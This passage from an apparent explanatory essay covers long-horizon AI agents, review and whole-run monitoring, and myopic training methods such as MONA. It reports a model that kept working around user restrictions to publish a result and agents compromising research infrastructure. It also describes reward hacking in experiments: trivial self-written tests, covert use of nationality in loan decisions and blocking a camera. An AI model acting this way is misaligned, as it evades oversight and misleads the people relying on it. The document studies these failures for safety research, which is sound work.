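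The manager could also leave the job whole and review it once at the end. If that review catches nine in ten failures, and someone then redoes the job correctly, success rises to 95%. But the work to redo averages 7.2 hours, compared with about 37 minutes when someone reviews every part. A second attempt at the whole job may also fail. If the same agent gets one more try at any rejected work, with the same chance of failing as before, success is about 91% with hourly reviews and 73% with one review at the end. Dividing the job therefore reduces the work needed to fix the failures a review catches, but it achieves nothing without reviews.

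METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If the agent is four times as fast, the reviewer has a new part to examine every 15 minutes. Sixteen careful reviews of 20 minutes each would take more than five hours, a third of the time the programmer would have needed to do the job alone.

#### If the failure rate falls during a task

With the newer formula, cutting up a job can do harm. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 has only an 88% chance of completing a separate one-hour task. If each part of the database job is as risky as a separate task, the manager gets these results:

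| | Constant failure rate | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job, no review | 50% | 50% |
| 16 parts, no review | 50% | 12% |
| 16 parts, nine in ten failures caught and corrected | 93% | 82% |

The 12% is probably too pessimistic. METR's data record whether an agent completed a task of a given length, but not when it went wrong, so a falling failure rate could reflect differences between tasks. Suppose an agent always fails half of all tasks and always completes the other half. Its failure rate across all the tasks would look high at first and then drop to zero, though its chance of success on any particular task never changed. An hour in the middle of a job also differs from a separate one-hour task, because the agent has already learned how the old database works. The manager loses that advantage only by giving each part to an agent that starts with no knowledge of the job.

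Differences between tasks also weaken the assumption that someone redoes failed parts correctly. If the agent cannot convert one table of the pharmacy's database, sending the table back will only make it fail again. The pharmacy then needs a programmer or a different model.

#### Work that doesn't divide neatly

Dividing a job into hour-long parts works only if a reviewer can judge each part separately, which many long tasks don't allow. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried.

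A reviewer may approve every hour of such work and still miss that the agent started in the wrong direction, because every later step can look competent. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In METR's November tests, models also had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. That judgment required expertise, so a reviewer with less knowledge or less time would probably catch far fewer than nine in ten failures on such work.

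Companies that use agents for long tasks already rely on people to step in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that supervision contributed a good deal to the agents' success, but we can't tell how many of those tasks would have failed without help, because OpenAI's researchers presumably stepped in where they saw trouble.

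### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculations so far assume that each mistake is independent of earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a simple task that required neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

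If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At s = 0.5, a model with 99% accuracy per step completes 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 693. This is the constant-failure-rate model counted in steps instead of minutes. It explains how a small improvement in accuracy that hardly shows on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent completes.

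Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best model that answered without writing out any reasoning had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so some of the decline came from length alone. The more mistakes the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Larger models were no less prone to it.

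In the adding task, the failure rate rose during a run, whereas the later analysis of METR's data found that it fell. Both can be true, because every step in the adding task was equally hard, while METR's tasks vary a great deal in difficulty. For a model with this weakness, splitting the task into shorter runs might itself help a little. After a fresh start, the model would no longer see its old mistakes, though any error in the running total would carry over unless someone corrected it.

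Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes had little or no effect on models that reason in writing before they answer, and that these models could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, couldn't manage four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. Today's agents generally reason this way, so self-conditioning is now a weak argument for short tasks. But the experiment covered only mechanical work, and a model that adds numbers correctly 2,000 times may still misunderstand what its user wants.

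### Keeping the task long and watching the whole run

A reviewer who sees one part of a task at a time can miss a pattern that runs through many parts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, steps that each looked acceptable added up to a result that nobody would have approved.

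The length of the run mattered in at least one of these incidents. A user had told the model to share a result only inside the company, but the model followed the task's general instructions to publish it. It spent about an hour finding a way to do so, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI soon withdrew the result, but other people had already seen it and used it in their own work. A review after half an hour might have prevented this, but waiting to review the finished job would have been too late.

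OpenAI paused access to the model, but it didn't respond by making the tasks shorter. Instead, it made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, after finding that its models became worse at remembering them.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run, called a *trajectory*, and looks for signs that the model is working around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue.
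- It made it easier for users to inspect long runs and see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

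This is the main alternative to shorter tasks, and it suits developers who want agents for work that takes days. There is still little evidence for it. OpenAI tested its own system, didn't report a catch rate, and noted that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. A few weeks without incident among a limited number of users can't rule out rare failures. On the day OpenAI published the account, it also shut down a service it used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure, Help Net Security reports. We can learn little about the new monitor from that separate incident, except that a monitor can protect only the runs it covers.

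Whole-run monitoring also depends on how capable the monitor is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged agents pursuing a second task alongside the assigned one. Accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This limits how well a company can monitor its strongest model, because it has no stronger model to use as the monitor.

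Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly interrupts 1% of hours, it will interrupt about 15% of 16-hour runs at least once. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Users who see many false alarms may start to dismiss all alarms, including real ones.

One advantage of short runs is that they give a persistent agent less time to keep trying to get past a restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts and about 63% over 100. But ten short runs can contain as many attempts as one long run, so the limit helps only if someone notices the attempts and stops them between runs.

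The pharmacy can combine the two methods. Its agent could stop after each part of the database job, and the reviewer could read the record of all earlier parts before approving the next. Because mistakes in supplier orders and patient messages are hard to undo, the agent would have to wait for approval before sending them. These checks don't change what the agent aims for. If training has taught it to keep shortages out of the records, it will continue after every review in which the reviewer misses the omission, and only a change in training would remove its reason for doing so.

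## Training on short-term reward with far-sighted approval

Designers could remove the pharmacy agent's incentive for multi-step hacks by shortening the optimisation horizon to a single step. But the agent would then be useless unless something replaced the lost foresight. An insulin order costs money on Monday and prevents a shortage on Friday, so training only on immediate reward would teach the agent never to order insulin.

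A person can supply the foresight instead. The chief pharmacist looks at Monday's order, expects it to prevent a shortage and immediately gives it a high score. The agent learns to place such orders, although nothing that happens on Friday affects Monday's score. The fourth premise is that this arrangement can make the agent useful without giving it a reason to pursue harmful long-term plans.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

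In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with the goal of minimising recorded shortages might do so in a way nobody wants. An approval-directed agent would act that way only if it expected the overseer to approve.

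In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Lindner, a member of the team, told Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that the project began as a study of *process supervision*, which rewards the steps of a piece of work as well as its result. Developers now often use that term for training that scores every step but still reinforces each one according to the sum of all later scores, whereas MONA gives a step no credit for what comes after it.

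Suppose the agent takes an action at step *i*, and the reward for that step is *r*ᵢ. The two methods reinforce the action according to these totals:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

$$\text{MONA: } r_i + A_i$$

*A*ᵢ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

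In the slow hack, the agent reclassifies an expensive drug as "special order only" and lets the stock run down weeks later. Suppose the pharmacist finds the reclassification slightly odd and scores it −1, leaving the record alone scores 0, and running down the stock earns 5 points. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the reclassification with −1 + 5 = 4 points and reinforces it. MONA credits it with −1, so the agent learns to leave the record alone.

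The pharmacist can prevent the hack without suspecting a trick, as long as its first step looks a little worse than the honest alternative. But if somebody else had already reclassified the drug, MONA would still reinforce running down the stock, because that action earns its 5 points immediately.

#### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues formalize this argument with a *causal influence diagram*, which has an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action.

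Monday's order affects Monday's stock, which affects Tuesday's stock, and so on until Friday's reward. In ordinary training, Friday's reward counts towards Monday's action, so the agent has an incentive to control everything along that path. This could include the stock records or the pharmacist's opinion of the agent, if they affect later rewards. Under MONA, only Monday's reward and approval count towards Monday's action, and neither is affected by what happens later in the week.

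According to Theorem 3.1 of the paper, a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. An agent in ordinary training has an incentive to control the later states and rewards too.

The agent therefore still has a reason to make a bad order look wise to the pharmacist. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and researchers dispute whether a system trained this way would itself ignore the future.

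### Three experiments

The team tested MONA on three tasks, each designed so that ordinary training would lead to a multi-step hack. The agent in two of the tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that is weak by current standards.

#### Writing tests and then passing them

In the coding task, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score, which depended mainly on the share of tests the program passed, counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

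After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so the agent's program passed them all by returning its input unchanged. On average over ten runs of each method, the agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on separate tests that the researchers had kept back.

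Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came from whether the program's score could reinforce the choice of tests. But MONA gives the agent no reason to avoid trivial tests if the overseer rates them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't try a version in which trivial and thorough tests earned equal scores. Lindner expects that the agent would still not have written trivial tests, because it wasn't inclined to at the start, but Filan pointed out that such tests are also the easiest to write.

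#### Deciding loans without using nationality

In the loan task, the agent had to accept or reject an applicant without considering nationality. It first summarised the application, and a monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality. It then decided from the summary alone.

The researchers invented the applications so that breaking the rule would pay. Nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without nationality was

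$$0.7\times 1 + 0.3\times(-1) = 0.4$$

With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than this, so it must have been using the forbidden information. The monitor missed it, and penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and compared the decisions with the original correct answers. The ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

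In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent in ordinary training still used nationality without mentioning it. The monitor's penalty therefore seems to have had little effect on either method, and the result depended on whether the loan decision could reinforce how the agent wrote the summary.

The task also required little foresight from the overseer. Applications contained about five to ten relevant facts, and the agent could put all of them in its summary. Lindner expects that longer applications and shorter summaries would have reduced MONA's performance, unless the overseer also rewarded the agent for choosing useful facts.

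#### Blocking a camera

The camera task is a game on a 4 × 4 grid, based on an idea that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that pushes in one box in 10 steps scores 0.90. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. If that takes 20 steps, it scores 1.80.

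Here the researchers had to add an approval score, because pushing a box towards the hole earns no reward until the box falls in. They first created an agent that always pushed in exactly one box, then based the approval for each action on how much reward that agent could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help an agent that will push in only one box, so blocking it earned no extra approval.

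The researchers then varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step to the full 50. At 1 step, which is the MONA setting, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent first hacked in games where the boxes' starting positions left only a few steps between blocking the camera and getting the extra reward. With a long enough horizon, it hacked in every game.

To imitate an overseer who makes mistakes, the team added random errors to the approval scores. Agents with very short horizons then often failed to push in any box, because they had little except the faulty approval to guide them. Agents with somewhat longer horizons could use real rewards to make up for the errors, and still did not carry out the hack. Lindner puts the safe range of horizons at something like 5 to 15 steps. Larger errors raised the lower end of this range, because the agent needed more steps to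 do the task well. The upper end stayed the same, because the hack took as long as before.

In another version, blocking the camera took up to three boxes instead of one. The hack then took more steps, so the safe horizon was longer. In practice, designers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they can't read a safe horizon off a graph as the researchers did.

The last test started with an agent that hacked every time, and training it with MONA made it stop. So the method can remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as make it less likely to discover one.

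These results show that MONA can prevent multi-step hacks, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks where hacking was likely. They also tried an auction game in which two agents could earn more by secretly taking turns to win at very low prices. Ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion, so the game couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

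### Horizons between one step and all of them

The camera task used a compromise between MONA and ordinary training that Farquhar and colleagues call *M-step myopia*. In simplified form, an action is reinforced by the real rewards of the next *M* steps, and approval covers whatever comes later:

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\dots+\gamma^{M-1}r_{i+M-1}+\gamma^{M-1}A_{i+M-1}$$

When *M* is 1, this is MONA. The approval serves the same purpose as the terminal cost in control engineering, but a person supplies it. Unlike a discount factor, *M* sets a sharp cutoff. If *M* is 10 and γ is close to 1, the ninth later reward counts almost fully, while the tenth doesn't count at all.

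Even with the sharp limit, later rewards can affect the current action indirectly if *M* is greater than 1. When *M* is 2, for example, Friday's reward can't directly reinforce Wednesday's action, but it can change what the agent learns to do on Thursday, and Thursday's reward counts towards Wednesday's action. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than training on the full sum, but say that its effects are hard to predict.

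A longer horizon also doesn't always bring the agent closer to the highest total reward. The paper's appendix gives an example with two paths of three steps each. In Lindner's version, the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 points on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path.

| Steps counted | Upper path | Lower path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
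| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

If the 100 points came from a hack, an agent with a one-step horizon would start towards it, while an agent with a two-step horizon would not. A longer horizon therefore does not always lead to more hacking, and even an agent with the shortest horizon can carry out a long hack if every step towards it happens to earn a good score.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks. They argue that an agent is unlikely to stumble into a long hack, since most ways of looking good while doing harm are hard to find without searching for them. That is plausible for the special-order hack, in which the first step looks slightly odd, but less so for a hack whose first step is also ordinary good practice, such as asking for access to more of the hospital's records.

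### What breaks the method

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, some runs produced programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. The pharmacy agent could still mark a drug as discontinued on the day it runs out. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can detect and correct single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead them.

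That argument depends on how much the agent can do in one step. In this method, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its surroundings. If the pharmacy agent submits a month of orders and record changes at once, the whole special-order hack fits into one step, and MONA offers no protection. The pharmacist would have to find the hack among hundreds of changes.

Very small steps are easier to check for tricks but harder to judge for usefulness, because an overseer can learn little about a plan from a single mouse click. Lindner suggests making each step as large as possible while keeping it too small for the agent to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. A developer might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of waiting a day for the finished result. To find the limit, developers would have to work out how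 quickly an agent could do serious harm and test how well overseers judge steps of different lengths. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the safe size may be very small and hard to determine for systems much more capable than people.

The method also fails if approval depends on what actually happens after the action. This rules out a common way to produce scores with little human effort, in which a program completes the task many times from each step and rewards the steps that tend to lead to success.

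The researchers tried such a score in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval score. Because the agent didn't make that decision, it could no longer benefit from cooperating with its later self. But it learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality, and changing the nationality once again changed the decisions. Although the training was still myopic, the later outcome influenced it through the approval score.

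Between a pure prediction and an observed outcome, there are several ways to arrive at a score. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores an action | Example in the pharmacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how useful it would be if the overseer did the rest of the work | The pharmacist imagines managing the stock after this order | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
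| Predicts how useful it would be if the agent continued | The pharmacist judges the order, expecting the agent to place the later ones | Rejects good plans that the overseer can't understand |
| Asks a better forecaster | A research firm predicts how the order will affect the year's results | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Completes the task in a simulation or in reality | The pharmacist manages a simulated stockroom after the order | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
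| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulation | The agent manages the simulated stockroom itself | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real outcome | The pharmacist scores the order at the end of the year | Has the same incentives as ordinary training |

They expect the second of these methods to be the best choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have produced or carried out. The coding and loan experiments were meant to represent this method. But they support the ranking mostly by argument, since the experiments compared only a few of the methods, on small tasks.

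### The overseer has to predict the future

Every safe version of MONA moves the long-range prediction from the agent to the overseer. If designers shortened the horizon because the agent predicts poorly, they now depend on an overseer, whether a person or a program, that may predict no better. Even specialists in world politics had little skill at forecasting border changes 25 years ahead.

In the camera task, approval came from an agent that had already solved the game, and no real overseer could rely on having such an agent. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that agent with programs that learned from examples. One program estimated the chance that an action belonged to a well-behaved game, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two estimates was the approval score. The table compares the best of these learned overseers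 with the original results.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Games with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original findings without repeating the runs. The result for learned approval comes from a pilot study in which most settings had only one run and training was less than 1/600 as long as in the original. Heath acknowledges that an agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to block a camera with one. Longer training might have made the agent useful or brought back the hacking. The pilot does show that preventing hacks isn't evidence of good approval, because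 an overseer can also prevent them by giving scores from which the agent learns almost nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about imperfect overseers. If approval for each action equals the reward that an expert would earn after it, a MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. It may earn more, because it can pick an action that the expert wouldn't have chosen but can rate correctly. The expert may be mediocre at the task, but the theorem requires perfect forecasts of how well the expert would do. A pharmacist who places poor orders and also misjudges their effects doesn't meet this condition.

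#### How badly overseers judge future usefulness

Scientists face a similar problem when they judge research proposals. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether ratings of research ideas predict the results. Reviewers rated ideas from human experts and language models, other researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers then rated the finished work.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the ratings for effectiveness. Before the projects began, the AI ideas averaged 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The final difference is too uncertain to show that the human ideas were better, but the AI ideas no longer had the advantage reviewers had expected. The researchers who carried out the projects changed only details of the experiments, so changes to the ideas themselves can't explain the drop.

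*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) reports that the early reviewers often assumed a method would work and rarely examined how the researchers would test it. A MONA overseer with the same habit would have reinforced ideas that sounded effective. Judging these projects also required a much shorter forecast than judging a decision whose effects appear years later.

An AI system may also learn to cause such errors. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, each of whom wanted a product with a particular feature. The chatbot knew which products had the feature, but the customer had to ask it to find out. A purchase was worth −1 if the product lacked the feature and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product had it. Buying nothing was worth 0.

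In one set of experiments, another language model rated the chatbot on the customer's behalf immediately after each conversation. During training, the ratings rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. The ratings depended on what the customer expected, and the chatbot had learned to raise those expectations. For example, it claimed that two televisions had the high-resolution screen a customer wanted, when neither did.

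Liang and colleagues propose the opposite of MONA's rule. The evaluator sees a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it had the right feature before giving a rating. Because the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, lying no longer improves the rating. Under this method, the value of the purchases rose during training and ended above zero. Chatbots trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

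Farquhar and colleagues reply that the chatbot's lie is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to stop, and that showing overseers the outcome can bring back multi-step hacks. The loan experiment supports them. But the two sets of results are compatible, because seeing the outcome improves the overseer's judgment when it exposes the harm and worsens it when the harm produces the good result. The lie is obvious once the customer sees a television without the promised screen. In the loan task, the overseer sees a decision that matches the records, which looks excellent and gives no sign that the agent used nationality.

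The pharmacy agent can do both kinds of harm. If it exaggerates how much a new supplier will save, the pharmacist will find out from next month's bills. It can also keep shortages out of the records, which would make next month's report look better than it should. A designer who chooses a single rule for all of the agent's actions will leave one of these problems unsolved.

#### Why the errors may do less harm

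An overseer's mistakes are most dangerous when training searches for them. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each of five steps, which gives 100,000 possible plans. If the overseer would badly overrate one plan in 1,000, ordinary training has about 100 such plans to find. A MONA agent that goes through the five steps compares only 50 actions. If the overseer also badly overrates one action in 1,000, the chance that any of the 50 is overrated is about 5%:

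$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 0.05$$

Real training doesn't try every plan, and a MONA agent meets many different situations, so these numbers show only the difference in scale. An overrated action also tends to do less damage than an overrated plan, because a MONA agent learns to take the action when the opportunity arises but not to spend several earlier steps creating it.

*Stop Summation* (2025) shows how adding up scores can magnify a judge's errors. The researchers trained a language model on reasoning problems, with another model scoring each step. The scoring model gave high scores to steps in which the language model was still thinking. When training added up the scores of all later steps, the language model learned to keep producing such steps and never solve the problem. The researchers got better results by replacing the sum with the lowest score among the current and later steps, which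 extra steps couldn't raise.

That remedy still counts later steps, so it isn't MONA. MONA might not have solved the problem, because an agent that considers only the current score will also keep thinking if a thinking step scores higher than an attempt at a solution. The error arose because the scoring model gave thinking steps higher scores, and summing the scores made it worse.

The pattern of the overseer's errors matters as well as their size. Moderate random errors tend to do little harm, because they favour a hack no more often than anything else. Lindner told Filan that they did less damage in the camera task than he had expected. But Farquhar and colleagues found that very large random errors led to more hacking than having no approval score at all. Lindner also suspects that an overseer could safely score actions by how well an agent that moves at random would do afterwards, since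 such an agent would sometimes reach a good result by chance but probably wouldn't find a hack.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a pharmacist always underestimates the harm of small record changes, the agent can learn to make these changes every day. Lindner hopes people will correct this bias once the agent's behaviour makes it visible, but considers it an open question whether common human biases ever lead them to reward the first steps of a hack.

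#### When better foresight makes the overseer less safe

The defence fails when an overseer correctly foresees a good result but not how the agent will achieve it. Suppose the agent proposes to reclassify an expensive drug, and three pharmacists score the proposal.

- One sees no purpose in the change and gives it a low score.
- Another predicts that recorded shortages will fall, doesn't ask why, and gives it a high score.
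- The third understands that shortages will fall only in the records, and gives it a low score.

Only the pharmacist with the middling forecast reinforces the hack. Filan made this point to Lindner, who agreed that it was possible but couldn't think of many realistic cases. Lindner argued that people who can predict the result will usually also see the steps that lead to it.

Lindner accepts prediction markets as an exception. In a market on the pharmacy's recorded shortages, traders earn money by predicting the number and have no reason to explain their predictions. If one of them notices that the reclassification will hide shortages, their trades will lower the forecast of recorded shortages, and the overseer will approve a hack that nobody has described to them.

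Filan suggests another case, in which the agent hands the work to someone or something else. The pharmacy agent might hire a purchasing firm and promise it a bonus for every month without a recorded shortage. The pharmacist can correctly predict that the firm will earn its bonus without knowing how. Lindner agrees that approving such a step brings the later outcome back into the score. Forbidding delegation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary requests to colleagues are also delegation.

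Attempts to improve the overseer's forecasts can create the same problem, because forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. If the hospital trains a forecasting program on several years of its own records, and the agent hid shortages during those years, the program will learn that reclassified drugs rarely run short. It will then recommend approving more reclassifications, even though it never observes the result of the action it is scoring.

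The hospital could train the program only on events that the agent can't influence, such as flu outbreaks and delays at the factories that make its medicines. That would keep the agent's past hacks out of the approval score. But the overseer also has to predict the effects of the agent's actions, and the program would not have been trained to do that.

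## Whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted system

Suppose a grandmaster trains a chess program by scoring each move out of 10 as soon as the program makes it. The training is completely myopic, because only a move's own score reinforces it. But a chess move is good or bad because of what can follow it, so the program will earn higher scores if it learns to calculate ahead. After enough practice, it may search as deeply as a program that earns points only for winning.

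The fifth premise is that systems trained on a short horizon stay short-sighted. The chess program shows that this is false if "short-sighted" means unable to plan, but it may still be true if the word means not caring about what happens later.

Suppose the best move is worth 9 points but leads to a complicated position, in which the program will average 6 points per move over its next ten moves. A dull exchange of pieces is worth 7 points and leads to a simple position, in which it will average 9. Two programs may calculate equally far ahead and still choose differently. One that maximizes only its current score plays the best move, while one that also counts its later scores exchanges pieces, giving up 2 points now to gain about 30 over the next ten moves.

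*Open Problems with Myopia* gives a similar example, in which a short-sighted system imitates a person. The system would never suggest an overly simple plan just to make the person's later actions easier to imitate. The essay also states that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

A system that plans ahead without caring about the future already has the planning skill a schemer would need, so its safety depends on what it cares about.

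### The dispute over myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training costs a great deal and has no clear safety benefit. The argument has four premises:

1. To train a useful agent this way, the supervisor has to predict how each action will turn out.
2. An agent that is scored on such predictions benefits from long-term planning as much as an agent in ordinary training does.
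3. The two kinds of training therefore differ mainly when the agent can interfere with its own training, by tampering with the scores or manipulating the supervisor.
4. Myopic training gives little practical protection against either.

Ngo illustrates the drawback with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. Its designers only had to reward it for winning. If they had needed to score each move, they would have had to understand the moves better than the program did, and Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

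The claim about planning rests on a formula. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval for action a in state s. Whatever the approval scores are, a designer can construct a reward that makes an ordinary, far-sighted agent choose the same actions:

$$R = M(s,a)-\gamma\,\max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the last term is the approval for the best action available there. Suppose γ is 0.9, and on Monday the pharmacist gives 8 points for ordering insulin and 4.5 for not ordering it. On Tuesday, the best available action will score 10 if the agent ordered and 5 if it didn't. The formula gives these rewards:

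$$\text{order: } 8-0.9\times 10=-1 \qquad\qquad \text{don't order: } 4.5-0.9\times 5=0$$

The reward now looks like just a penalty for buying insulin. When a far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of Tuesday, it gets 8 and 4.5 again, so it also orders insulin. Both agents do better if they can predict a shortage.

Ngo accepts that an ordinary agent would look for chances to tamper with its scores, while a myopic one would have no systematic reason to. But Ngo doubts that an agent would discover tampering by accident if developers took basic precautions. An agent that tampered on purpose would already have the intentions the training was meant to prevent.

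Ngo illustrates manipulation with an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a bestseller containing pro-AI propaganda, and a supervisor has to score the opening paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the supervisor predicts the book in detail, they effectively read the propaganda, may be persuaded by it and may then score the opening too highly. They could avoid the propaganda by predicting the book only vaguely, but then they couldn't judge the novel.

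#### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended myopic training on different grounds, arguing that a small error in a reward can encourage a catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably won't. One well-known program learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each of its actions would not have approved of the circling. Simple rewards also tend to encourage an agent to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Approval encourages this only if the supervisor thinks it is a good idea.

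Shah doesn't dispute Ngo's formula. A reward built from approval scores would also be safe, but designers who write a reward directly will probably write a different one.

Ngo answered that useful approval has to take consequences into account. If a supervisor approves of whatever will bring in the most berries, the agent will learn to gain power when power helps it collect berries. Shah replied that the supervisor would object if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo responded that a supervisor who can notice such an attempt can also penalise it with an ordinary reward.

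A third researcher, Alex Turner, argued that a dangerous plan is unlikely to succeed because it would have to win approval at many independent steps. According to Ngo, these approvals are not independent, because the supervisor judges every step the same way. In the MONA experiments, moderate random errors in approval did little harm, as Shah and Turner would expect. But the hack in the loan task came back when approval depended on the final decision, which fits Ngo's warning about supervisors who look too closely at an action's consequences.

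Much of the disagreement is about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks they often do. Without working out the results, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs. Similarly, a pharmacist may refuse to falsify a record without predicting what would follow. Rules against such acts can forbid obvious wrongs, but the pharmacist still has to predict demand to decide how much insulin to order.

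Shah also assumes that the overseer, perhaps a person assisted by AI systems, is more capable than the agent. If the agent surpasses its overseer, Shah doesn't expect myopic training to do much better than ordinary training.

Ngo and Shah agree that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. Shah thinks myopic cognition is not particularly likely in generally intelligent systems and doesn't count it as a major benefit of myopic training. So even Shah's defence of the method doesn't rely on the fifth premise.

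### Imitation as a short-sighted goal

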